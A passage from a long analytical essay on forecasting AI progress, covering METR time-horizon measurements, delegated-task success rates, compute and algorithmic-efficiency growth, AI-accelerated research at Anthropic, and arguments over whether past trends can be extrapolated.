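Another objection is that researchers decide what to delegate. Trying an agent takes little effort, so they may hand over jobs they expect it to fail at, which would make agents look worse than they are. Or they may keep the hardest jobs for themselves, in which case the true gap is even bigger than Naam's. The success rate could also have risen between March and October because researchers learned which jobs suit an agent, or risen by less than the models improved because researchers delegated more ambitious jobs. OpenAI cautions that its figures don't isolate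 changes in capability.

With that caution, the growth in OpenAI's data depends on the success rate used. Naam found that the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. But agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour jobs in October, compared with 23% of jobs half as long in March, so the length of job they could complete at that lower success rate more than doubled in seven months. Fitting a curve like METR's to the two success rates for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling roughly every five months. That growth is slower than METR's latest figure but far from a plateau.

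Both findings could be right if agents are getting better at hard jobs faster than they are becoming dependable at easy ones. A customer who checks every result would benefit straight away from agents that can do harder jobs, but one who wants to stop checking has to wait for dependable agents, which may take a long time judging by Naam's evidence.

Naam's critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies he measured. He uses little if any Anthropic data because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Outsiders have little other evidence because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment to avoid helping competitors. One public statistic does suggest rapid progress. Anthropic calculated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. "Led" means completing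 most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and some of the ratings come from Claude itself, so the number can't be compared with OpenAI's.

An Anthropic lead probably explains only a small part of the gap. At the pace of progress METR currently measures, Anthropic would have to be about a year and a half ahead of OpenAI to explain the whole gap, and hardly anyone believes it is. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are about level on Epoch's index. Fable scored higher on Epoch's staff work but still fell short of the standard. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing success rates for delegated tasks in the same form as OpenAI's.

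### Do equal steps on a chart mean equal progress?

All these comparisons assume that time horizons are a reliable measure. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In October, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their paper, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaces METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve whose shape is estimated from the data.

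The curve was close to a straight line in most places but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI system than one that takes three. A system whose horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

To test whether the new curve was more accurate, the statisticians split METR's 79 families of similar tasks into five groups. They fitted the curve to four groups at a time and predicted results on the fifth. The curve was more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures. The largest corrections were for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's original margins of error.

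This does not undermine the claim that time horizons have grown exponentially, which Nguyen and Fithian explicitly do not dispute. If anything, it makes recent progress more impressive. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes, and models took about two years to reach Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes. Much of that rise was across the flat stretch, where longer horizons required little added ability. The rise from 50 minutes to Opus 4.5's five hours was across a steeper stretch and took about nine months.

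The finding does make it riskier to extend the trend. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should stay on the straight line. If difficulty levels off again somewhere beyond 30 hours, a small improvement could lengthen the horizon from days to weeks, and the chart would misleadingly show an explosion. If difficulty rises steeply there, the chart could show a plateau even though models were improving as fast as before.

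METR also has the least data on the longest tasks. According to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), people had been timed completing only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January 2026 suite, and METR estimated the times for the rest. That update's change of tasks alone made progress since 2023 look about 20% faster. Cotra doesn't take the latest horizons literally, partly because of the guesswork about long tasks.

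Outside software, the time a task takes a human may hardly work at all as a measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier studies that found human time was a poor guide to AI success in understanding video and across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If a two-hour task in some profession is no harder for a model than a ten-minute one, we learn very little from a "two-hour horizon" about what the model can do there, and nobody can extend the software trend to that profession.

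Anyone who says that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down is comparing the size of improvements made at different times. This requires a scale on which equal steps always represent equal improvement, as a kilogram always represents the same amount of mass. No measure of AI capability is known to have this property.

How much progress time horizons show depends on how we count it. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours two and a half months later. If every extra hour counts as the same amount of progress, AI progressed more in those months than in its entire previous history. If every doubling counts as the same amount, the gain was about one and a quarter doublings, compared with about six between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. We can't determine from these measurements which way of counting is right.

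The Epoch Capabilities Index has a similar difficulty, because the distance it shows between two models depends partly on the S-shaped function that converts capability into a benchmark score. Other functions could fit the scores about as well but would space the models differently. Plain percentages are no better, since a tiny improvement in accuracy on each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing a long task.

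Defenders of current methods can draw only a narrower conclusion from METR's chart than people often do. The length of software task that the best models complete half the time has been doubling every few months. That is remarkable, but it doesn't show that intelligence, or usefulness to a hospital, is doubling too. Sceptics' evidence has similar limits. A benchmark score that flattens near 100% shows that the benchmark has run out of hard questions, and a smaller gain on Epoch's index may not mean a smaller gain in ability. Naam's 33-fold gap is a ratio of hours, so it doesn't mean that the models are 33 times less capable than their scores suggest.

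These objections apply much less to rankings. A model that beats another on nearly every test is very probably more capable, even if nobody can say by how much. So there is good evidence that models have kept improving, but much weaker evidence about whether the improvement is exponential, steady or slowing.

An investor needs more than a ranking, but can avoid part of the problem by forecasting hours of work saved or revenue earned, which can be compared from year to year. OpenAI's figures on delegated tasks are closer to these measures than any benchmark score is, but they cover only seven months of work by one company's researchers, who are among the people most likely to get good results from an agent.

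## Whether computing power and new ideas will keep arriving

AI models have improved while the inputs to AI development grew every year, so anyone who assumes that progress will continue is also making an assumption about those inputs. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, splits the past decade's growth into three parts. Each year, chips improved so that a dollar bought about 1.5 times as much computing power, and companies spent about 2.5 times as much on hardware. Better methods also cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, which has the same effect as tripling the number of chips. Multiplied together, these gains increased what the researchers call "effective compute" by a factor of roughly 11 a year, which they round down to 10.

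### How long compute can keep growing

Spending is the part that investors control, and it can't keep growing at the old rate for long. The four largest companies' guidance for 2026 totals about $730 billion in capital spending. If that grew 2.5-fold each year, it would pass $11 trillion in 2029, close to a tenth of world output. Their spending is already growing more slowly, by 84% in the year to the third quarter, but even that rate would bring it to about $4.5 trillion in 2029.

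Chip factories set another limit. AI chips compete with chips for phones and other products for the most advanced production lines. While AI uses a small share of that capacity, AI chip production can grow faster than the capacity does, because lines can be switched from other products. In a hypothetical case where AI's share rose from 20% to 80% over two years while total capacity grew by 20% a year, AI chip production would grow an average of 2.4-fold each year. After that, only the remaining fifth of capacity could be switched to AI. Once it had been, AI chip production could grow no faster than total capacity, although each chip might still get better. The same slowdown would eventually occur with any starting share.

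*METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, predicted that time horizons would grow more slowly in 2026 or 2027 because of a similar limit on reinforcement learning's share of compute. This slowdown has not happened so far.

AI revenue can fund some of AI's further growth, because developers can use it to buy more compute, which should produce better models and more revenue. However, a developer whose models disappoint customers can afford fewer chips for the next ones. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the leading developers' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of eightfold in early 2026. Growth has since slowed. Anthropic's 47% rise in the third quarter is equivalent to about 4.7-fold a year, and OpenAI's revenue was flat for two months in the autumn.

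Experts consider such a wide range of outcomes plausible for AI progress by 2030 that their assessments are little help to a company signing a 15-year lease. In the second International AI Safety Report, written with guidance from over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found current trends consistent with continued improvement. They also considered it plausible that progress would level off for lack of data or energy, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research. Genewein and colleagues think the trend might continue to the end of the decade without a major obstacle, which would multiply effective compute by 1,000, but that current methods might also reach their limits by then.

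Compute is nevertheless easier to forecast than ideas. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that compute trends have predictive value because they follow from the economics of hardware. They still want independent researchers to test compute-based forecasts as severely as others test climate models.

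### How researchers estimate progress in methods

Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they estimate it as a residual. They measure how much models have improved, work out how much of this the extra compute explains, and credit better methods with the rest. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the residual more precisely by comparing an older model with a newer, better one. It is the compute the older model's developers would have needed to match the newer model, using the methods of their own time and with about three months to adapt, divided by the compute the newer model actually used. If they would have needed 12 times the older model's compute, and the newer model used four times as much as the older one, better methods account for the remaining factor of three.

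A residual includes every error in the other measurements. If the newer model secretly used eight times as much compute, its developers' methods improved only 1.5-fold. Such errors are likely because, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), outsiders have only uncertain estimates of the compute behind models released since 2024. The paper collects estimates of how fast methods improve, which range from 1.5-fold a year for pretraining small models to tenfold a year for all stages of training together. Over five years, these rates would compound to about 8-fold and 100,000-fold.

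The lowest figure is from Gundlach and colleagues, who found that pretraining methods improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale but 2.5-fold at the scale of the largest models. Much of the progress therefore appears only when developers train bigger models. For example, a new method might save no compute on a small model, half on a medium one and nine-tenths on a very large one. A developer who trained larger models each year would see the saving grow, and this would look like a stream of new methods even if nobody had found another. If the models stayed the same size, the developer would get the saving only once.

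This makes it harder to treat computing power and new ideas as separate inputs. If compute stopped growing, some of what researchers now count as algorithmic progress would probably stop too. However, Gundlach's figures cover only pretraining, and gains from reinforcement learning may depend on scale differently.

### What would happen if compute stopped growing

Cunningham and colleagues set out two economic models that can help answer this. The simpler one adapts the economist Charles Jones's 1995 account of innovation, which often takes the form

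Ȧ = L^λ A^(1−β)

- **A** is algorithmic efficiency. It doubles when developers need half as much compute for the same result.
- **Ȧ** is the speed at which A rises.
- **L** is the amount of research labour.
- **λ** sets how much it helps to add researchers.
- **β** sets how quickly new improvements get harder to find.

Dividing both sides by A gives A's percentage growth rate, L^λ A^(−β). If the number of researchers is fixed and β is above zero, this rate falls as A rises. Past studies of software and AI point to diminishing returns of this kind.

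Their other model adds AI's help with research. Better algorithms and more training compute make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find better algorithms faster. A 1% rise in A speeds up discovery by a further *f*% because it makes AI more capable. When *f* is smaller than β, progress still slows unless some outside input grows. When *f* is larger, progress speeds up even with fixed compute and the same number of researchers.

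Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would start to accelerate in a self-sustaining way if each extra unit on the Epoch Capabilities Index made research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each unit has raised research productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of their own productivity. That is about 60% of the required gain, and they think the figure has been rising.

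A small example shows what this could mean for a stall. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, so that effective compute grows 12-fold. Then compute and the number of researchers both stop growing. Let β be 0.5 and let *f* be either zero or 0.3, which is 60% of β. Starting from A = 1, algorithmic efficiency after *t* years is

A(t) = (1 + 1.10(β − *f*)*t*)^(1/(β − *f*))

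where 1.10 is the continuous growth rate that triples A in a year. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same amount of capability. This roughly fits the steady rise that Ho and colleagues found in their capability scores over years when compute grew exponentially.

| Illustrative case | Gain in year 1, compared with a year before the halt | Gain in year 5 | Gain in year 10 | Ten-year total, in years of earlier progress |
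|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers without AI's help | 35% | 13% | 7% | 1.5 |
| Researchers with AI's help | 40% | 22% | 14% | 2.3 |

Most of the drop comes at once, because growth in training compute had supplied more than half of the earlier gains. Capability keeps improving, but a decade of work yields only as much progress as developers used to make in about 18 months. With AI's help, the decade yields about 28 months' worth. The example may overstate progress, since it leaves out Gundlach's finding that some algorithmic progress needs larger models. But if AI's contribution rose from 9% to well above 15%, algorithmic progress would accelerate despite the halt.

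### Can anyone count on new discoveries?

Algorithmic progress can be steady without great discoveries. According to Genewein and colleagues, the past decade's gains came largely from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer, the 2017 network design behind most of today's language models. When thousands of people are looking for small improvements, their combined progress can be fairly predictable even though individual results are not.

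Major AI discoveries are too rare to forecast reliably. The transformer and the reasoning models of 2024 appeared about seven years apart. If changes of that size arrived at random, once every seven years on average, there would be about a 50% chance of at least one in the next five years. But two events are far too few to establish a rate. It would be equally rash to rule out another discovery by 2031 or to borrow money on the assumption that there will be one.

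The better argument for expecting discoveries is that AI has begun to make them. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many other results in computer science. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, can all hold at once. Trying every combination of *n* variables takes up to 2^*n* steps. Under the hypothesis, any method would need at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero. The refutations show that the exponent can grow more slowly than *n*, so no such *c* exists.

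Genewein and colleagues cite both refutations, along with other AI results from the same year. One proves that a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can produce infinite values in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Another proves the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns when quantum computers can greatly outperform ordinary ones. Alpöge, working with Claude, then proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

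These results are strong evidence that AI can produce new ideas. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is especially relevant because it consists of a better algorithm, which is also what AI researchers look for. However, a computer needs little computing power to check a formal proof, while testing an idea in machine learning usually means training a model with it. If Gundlach is right, some of the most valuable ideas will look unremarkable in a small test. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If an AI system proposed a thousand promising ideas a day, most of them would have to wait for the computing power to test them.

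Some machine-learning work is closer to mathematics, in that a program can check the results. For example, Anthropic regularly asks its new models to make a piece of training code run faster, and a program can time the result. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

Cunningham and colleagues explain why such gains might bring only a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them 52 times cheaper. The total cost falls from 100 to about 51, so training becomes only about twice as efficient. Reducing the cost of that process further would save almost nothing. Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

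### How far AI speeds up research at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most direct evidence on whether AI can speed up machine-learning research as a whole. METR spent 11 weeks there with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's estimate that the pace of progress has roughly doubled applies to well-specified tasks. The underlying benchmark figure of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

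When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored below their actual ability, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, which would not exaggerate it.

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own.

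Anthropic redacted the information an outsider would need to check these conclusions, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic before or during the work and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's contribution.

There is some reason to doubt that Anthropic was exaggerating. In August, it told the public that AI had not yet doubled its pace of research. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate in its private report was just below a factor of two, and it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

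If AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra works through the reasons:

1. Better methods supply only part of the growth in effective compute. If training compute grows at its old rate, methods have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, she uses a range of 2 to 3.
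2. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that number, or between 4 and 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. This brings her to a rough figure of 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits surprisingly well, but such reports are poor evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May, criticized its sample size and the framing of its questions, and noted that people find such judgements difficult. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that its engineers now produce eight times as much code as before, and that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

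Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI helped Anthropic as much as having every employee work four times as fast would. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, whose research on this question others have built on, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's estimate is well above that range, so even people who follow the subject closely have been too cautious.

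Greenblatt's model of research makes the role of compute clearer. It assumes that

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Ten times as much labour would make progress about 3.5 times as fast with the same compute, and ten times as fast with ten times the compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with faster researchers has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. If Anthropic did so in proportion, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because compute for experiments can grow at a different rate.

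The disagreement is partly about how much of the acceleration to credit to AI, since AI would be the reason the extra compute was worth buying. It still matters to investors, because they would have to pay for the chips behind much of that acceleration. O’Shei (2026) points out in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that engineers with AI can write and debug an experiment in hours instead of days, but still have to wait for cluster time, electricity and clean data.

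The severity of this bottleneck depends on how well labour can replace experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula, more labour always helps, though by less and less. If researchers can't judge an idea without a large training run, extra labour would soon add almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues cite one inconclusive attempt to measure how well labour substitutes for experiments. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has proposed that developers publish how they allocate their compute. Regular figures for the compute used in experiments, alongside a measure of progress, would make this substitution much easier to estimate.

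### Are the gains bought with more computing per answer?

A developer can often get a better result by letting a model reason for longer or by running many copies at once. A time horizon is based on whether the model succeeded, regardless of what the attempt cost. If scores rose only because developers spent more on each answer, the gains would be worth much less to customers, who could hire a person once the model became too expensive.

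Falling prices are good evidence that this is not the whole explanation. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year since 2023, or by a factor of 13 on average across tests of reasoning, mathematics and science. Some of this reflects competition between suppliers, so they more cautiously estimate that the underlying compute cost falls by a factor of four or more each year. A result that is too expensive to be useful when a model first achieves it can therefore soon become affordable.

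But the newest models may need much more compute than the ones they replace, and a customer who always wants the best model won't see the same savings. The fall in cost also depends on the inputs continuing to improve. Suppose an agent needs $1,200 of compute for a job that a person would do for $200. If the cost falls fourfold each year, the agent matches the person in about 16 months. If only the hardware improves and the cost falls 1.5-fold each year, it takes nearly four and a half years, and by then the chips that companies are buying now will be close to worthless.

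## Whether a trend may be assumed to continue

Forecasting chips, money and ideas separately is hard, and many people skip it. They take a chart of AI capability that has risen for years and extend the line. Others look at the same chart and say that every exponential eventually flattens. Neither argument requires any knowledge of AI, so the dispute is partly about how much anyone can infer from a past trend alone.

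### How long should a trend last if nobody understands it?

The blogger Scott Alexander defended assuming that the trend in AI progress will continue in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026. He accepts that no process grows forever. In an epidemic, total cases grow exponentially until few people are left to infect and then level off, forming an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. But people can know that a curve will flatten without knowing when. Alexander says that people who expect AI to stop short of a particular level should therefore have a model of the process, with figures for factors such as data centre growth and better algorithms. If they have no model and treat AI as a mystery, they should explain why they reject the usual default for mysteries, which is that a trend will continue for about as long as it already has.

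This default is known as Lindy's law, after a New York delicatessen where comedians discussed one another's careers. It follows from assuming that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. Let *T* be the trend's total life and *t* its age now. The fraction of its life that has passed, *t*/*T*, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend will last more than *s* further years if *t*/*T* is below *t*/(*t* + *s*), and the chance of that is simply *t*/(*t* + *s*):

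P(*T* > *t* + *s* | *T* > *t*) = *t*/(*t* + *s*)

Alexander dates the trend from 2019, which made it seven years old. It therefore had a 7/9 chance of lasting two more years and a 2/9 (22%) chance of ending sooner.

The median remaining life is seven years, because 7/(7 + *s*) equals one-half when *s* is 7. The mean is infinite, because a few trends last extremely long. It is the sum of the chances of survival over all future years, and the total for the next *s* years, 7 ln(1 + *s*/7), grows without limit. That total is about 19 years over the next century and 35 over the next thousand years.

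Alexander writes that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but under the formula above, seven years is the median, not the mean. Ord (2023) shows in *The Lindy Effect* that the formula must be squared to give a mean of seven years. The chance of the trend ending within two years would then be 40%, and half of such trends would end within about three years. So people who agree that a trend will last "about as long again" can still disagree a great deal about the risk of it ending soon.

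### When did the trend begin?

The answer depends even more on the start date. These are the chances that the formula would have given in May 2026:

| Assumed start | Age | Ends within 2 years | Ends within 5 years | Ends within 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, when neural networks began winning image-recognition contests | 14 years | 13% | 26% | 52% |
| 2019, Alexander's date | 7 years | 22% | 42% | 68% |
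| September 2024, the first reasoning models | 1.7 years | 55% | 75% | 90% |

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander calls his starting date somewhat arbitrary. He lists landmarks in 2010, 2017, 2022 and 2024, and someone could defend any of them as the beginning.

The 2012 date fits Improvement, the claim that AI will keep getting more capable by some means. The 2024 date fits Methods, the claim that current methods will supply that progress, because training models to reason is a recent addition to those methods. The default therefore supports Improvement much more than Methods.

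Alexander's wording also supports a late start date for the trend. He says the rule predicts how long a trend will continue before it "changes shape", counting from the last change, and METR's time horizons began growing faster in 2024. But the next change could be another acceleration, so the 55% in the table is not the chance of a stall.

Ord notes that the rule can apply to anything that accumulates, such as the number of people who have bought an album, so it isn't obvious that we should count in years. The four largest AI spenders increased their capital spending by 84% in a year, and at that rate the total they have ever spent doubles in a little over a year. If the main threat to progress is that the money runs out, cumulative spending may be a better measure than time. The same rule would then give an even chance of the trend ending within a little over a year, instead of within seven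 years. To choose between the two measures, we need some idea of what could stop the trend, which the rule was meant to make unnecessary.

### When survival is evidence

The Princeton astrophysicist J. Richard Gott made this style of prediction famous. In 1969 he visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old, and gave it a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

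The physicist Carlton Caves tells this story in his first critique of Gott, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*. In a second paper with the same title, Caves (2008) argues that the random-moment argument has no predictive power. It does show that half of all things in progress are in the first half of their lives. But once we know how old a particular thing is, our forecast should depend on what we already believed about how long such things last. Gott's formula is correct only if those beliefs favour no particular time scale, which means that the probability of a total life *T* is proportional to 1/*T*².

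Caves tested how seriously Gott took the rule by offering him bets on six dogs, each more than ten years old. Caves offered to bet $1,000 on each dog that it would not live to twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of reaching that age, and Caves offered him two-to-one odds. Gott declined, and all six dogs died too soon for him to have won. The rule fails for dogs because everyone knows roughly how long dogs live.

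Ord gives a better reason to assume by default that a trend will continue. Suppose half of all trends are fragile, with a 50% chance of ending each year, and half are robust, with a 5% chance. Fewer than 1% of the fragile trends survive seven years, compared with 70% of the robust ones. A trend that has lasted seven years is therefore about 99% likely to be robust, and the estimated chance that it will end in the next year falls from 27.5% to about 5.5%. The estimate falls because we have learned which kind of trend it probably is, not because the trend has become stronger.

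After seven years in this example, we are nearly certain that the trend is robust, so further survival teaches us very little and the yearly risk stays near 5%. The expected remaining life keeps growing with age, as the default requires, only if the yearly risk could be arbitrarily low. Ord also finds that the effect disappears if the risk rises exponentially with age, as it does for elderly people. AI progress may be closer to that case than Alexander's default allows, because it has needed exponentially more money and chips, both of which are limited.

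### Does a trend need a cause?

Some critics reject the default altogether. They say that a trend is no evidence about the future unless its cause can be explained. For example, a driver who has covered 100 metres towards a wall that is now ten metres away should not expect to cover another 100.

They apply the same reasoning to Anthropic's revenue. Its annualized revenue rose from about $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in the spring of 2026, a 300-fold increase in three years. At that pace, it would reach $9 trillion after three more years and $2.7 quadrillion after six, about 24 times current world output. Growth has since slowed, to 47% in the third quarter of 2026.

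Defenders of the default can reply that it never predicted six more years of this, since it gives a three-year-old trend an even chance of ending within three years. But at the old pace, Anthropic's revenue would pass today's world output of about $111 trillion in roughly 4.3 years, and the formula gives a 3/(3 + 4.3) chance, or 41%, that the pace lasts that long. For anyone who knows the size of the world economy, one fact about where revenue comes from should reduce that chance almost to zero.

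An unexplained trend is still some evidence that progress will continue, although the critics say it is none. Ord's argument shows that survival helps to separate fragile trends from robust ones. Capability also has no known ceiling comparable to world output. In March 2025, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who was about to join Anthropic, considered the familiar comparison with people who build ever taller towers to reach the moon. He wrote that physical laws explain why towers can't get there, but nobody has found such a law for language models (*My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, 2025).

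Around 2021, Carlini himself was fairly certain that a model trained to predict the next token would never write coherently for more than a few paragraphs. He now asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to commit to it in advance and say what would change their mind. He still expects something to get in the way of exponential progress, but admits he has no idea what it will be.

### People who called the end too early

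Alexander's main historical evidence is a set of cases in which forecasters expected trends to flatten long before they did. The International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power would level off, but the amount installed kept growing at about the same rate. The United Nations made a similar mistake with birth rates, repeatedly predicting that their decline would slow in countries where it then continued. South Korea's rate may have stopped falling in 2025, but those of Colombia and Chile were still falling.

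His third example concerns AI itself. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fitted a plateau about as well as exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve stopped getting steeper on 6 June 2025. A sigmoid is halfway to its ceiling at that point, and the best models of the time had horizons of less than two hours, so the curve implied a ceiling of about three or four hours.

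One model had probably passed this ceiling already. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new results. It estimated the model's horizon at nearly five hours, with a margin of error from under two hours to 21. Opus 4.5 is not among the 15 models in the paper. OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models on the day the paper came out, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026). METR added one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, on 20 February and, after correcting a calculation error in early March, estimated its horizon at about 12 hours.

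The paper also contains a more interesting model, which the February releases could not confirm or refute. It treats a system's horizon as the base model's ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning, with each following its own sigmoid. The fit puts the turning point for base models in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. This forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flattens. METR's November results showed no such slowdown.

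Ge and colleagues were careful in their claims. They considered continued exponential growth plausible, tested their curves only on the data used to fit them, and said they wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile. They were right about this, because a sigmoid that has covered a tenth of the distance to its ceiling is only a tenth below a pure exponential, and METR's margins of error were much wider than that. Tiny differences in early data can therefore produce very different estimates of the ceiling, as METR explains. METR takes this as a reason not to fit sigmoids, but it is equally a reason not to claim that the data rule out a ceiling.

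Ge and colleagues prove that if several technologies each follow a sigmoid, and their effects multiply, the combined result can keep growing rapidly until the last one levels off. A trend that looks like one smooth process may therefore be a series of separate advances. If so, anyone who extends the trend is assuming that another advance as large as reasoning will arrive in time.

### Trends that did end

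By Alexander's account, the airspeed record rose as engineers improved each type of engine until it reached its limits and then replaced it with a better one, through three or four generations starting with propellers. The record stopped rising in 1976, at about 3,500 km/h. A faster aircraft would have needed another kind of engine, and no government or company wanted one enough to pay for it.

The clock rates of computer chips, the number of steps a processor takes each second, stopped rising because the chips would have run too hot. Intel's fastest desktop chips went from 33 million steps a second in 1990 to 3.8 billion in 2004. The default would then have given this 14-year pattern an even chance of lasting until 2018, but the trend ended almost at once, and two decades later the fastest desktop chips ran at only about 6 billion. Faster switching produces more heat, which manufacturers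 had kept down by lowering the voltage as they shrank the transistors. Below a certain voltage, though, too much current leaked through.

Computers kept improving after clock rates stalled, because manufacturers put several processors on each chip. Someone in 2004 could have correctly predicted the stall in clock rates and still been wrong to conclude that computing would stall. AI could likewise keep improving after one of today's methods reaches its limit, if developers find another way to use the chips.

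Carlini's example is the American space programme, which ran into a funding limit. NASA's funding grew about 40-fold in the seven years after 1958, and a reasonable person in the mid-1960s might have expected a base on the moon and people on Mars. Within about five years the programme's share of government spending had halved. Astronauts walked on the moon between 1969 and 1972, and nobody returned to its surface for the next five decades. Carlini thinks AI might be similar, because developers have also made much of their progress by spending vastly more each time.

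We can't tell from these examples, or from Alexander's, how often trends break. He chose forecasts that had predicted the end of a trend too early, and a sceptic can just as easily choose trends that people extended too far. Estimating the frequency fairly would require a sample of trends picked without knowing how they turned out, and neither side offers one. But in all three broken trends, a specialist could have identified the danger beforehand, whether it was the limits of an engine, the heat in a chip or a budget that depended on political support.

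### Which part of the line to extend

A forecaster who is sure that a trend will continue still has to decide how fast it is going. In January 2026, METR calculated that time horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. Extending each trend for a year from there gives 18, 35 and 87 hours. The actual horizon in November 2026 was about 40 hours, closest to the forecast based on the trend since 2023, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

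Ajeya Cotra's forecasts show how hard this choice is even for someone who knows the data well. In January, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20, and she added a few hours in case the recent speed-up was real. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had achieved half the increase she forecast for the year. It could also solve, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours.

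In March, Cotra guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. Unless they rise very sharply in December, that guess will turn out too high, just as her January median was too low. She correctly predicted growth both times but misjudged its pace, which matters to investors. Even if horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a company that plans for 100 hours and gets 40 will have bought capacity about five months too early.

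Single results can mislead in either direction. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at about 6.4 hours and GPT-5.4 at about 5.7, both after Opus 4.6. METR published both figures in mid-April, and readers could have taken them for the start of a plateau. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at about 17.4 hours, above the 16 hours that its tasks could measure reliably.

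### Where a causal model should replace the default

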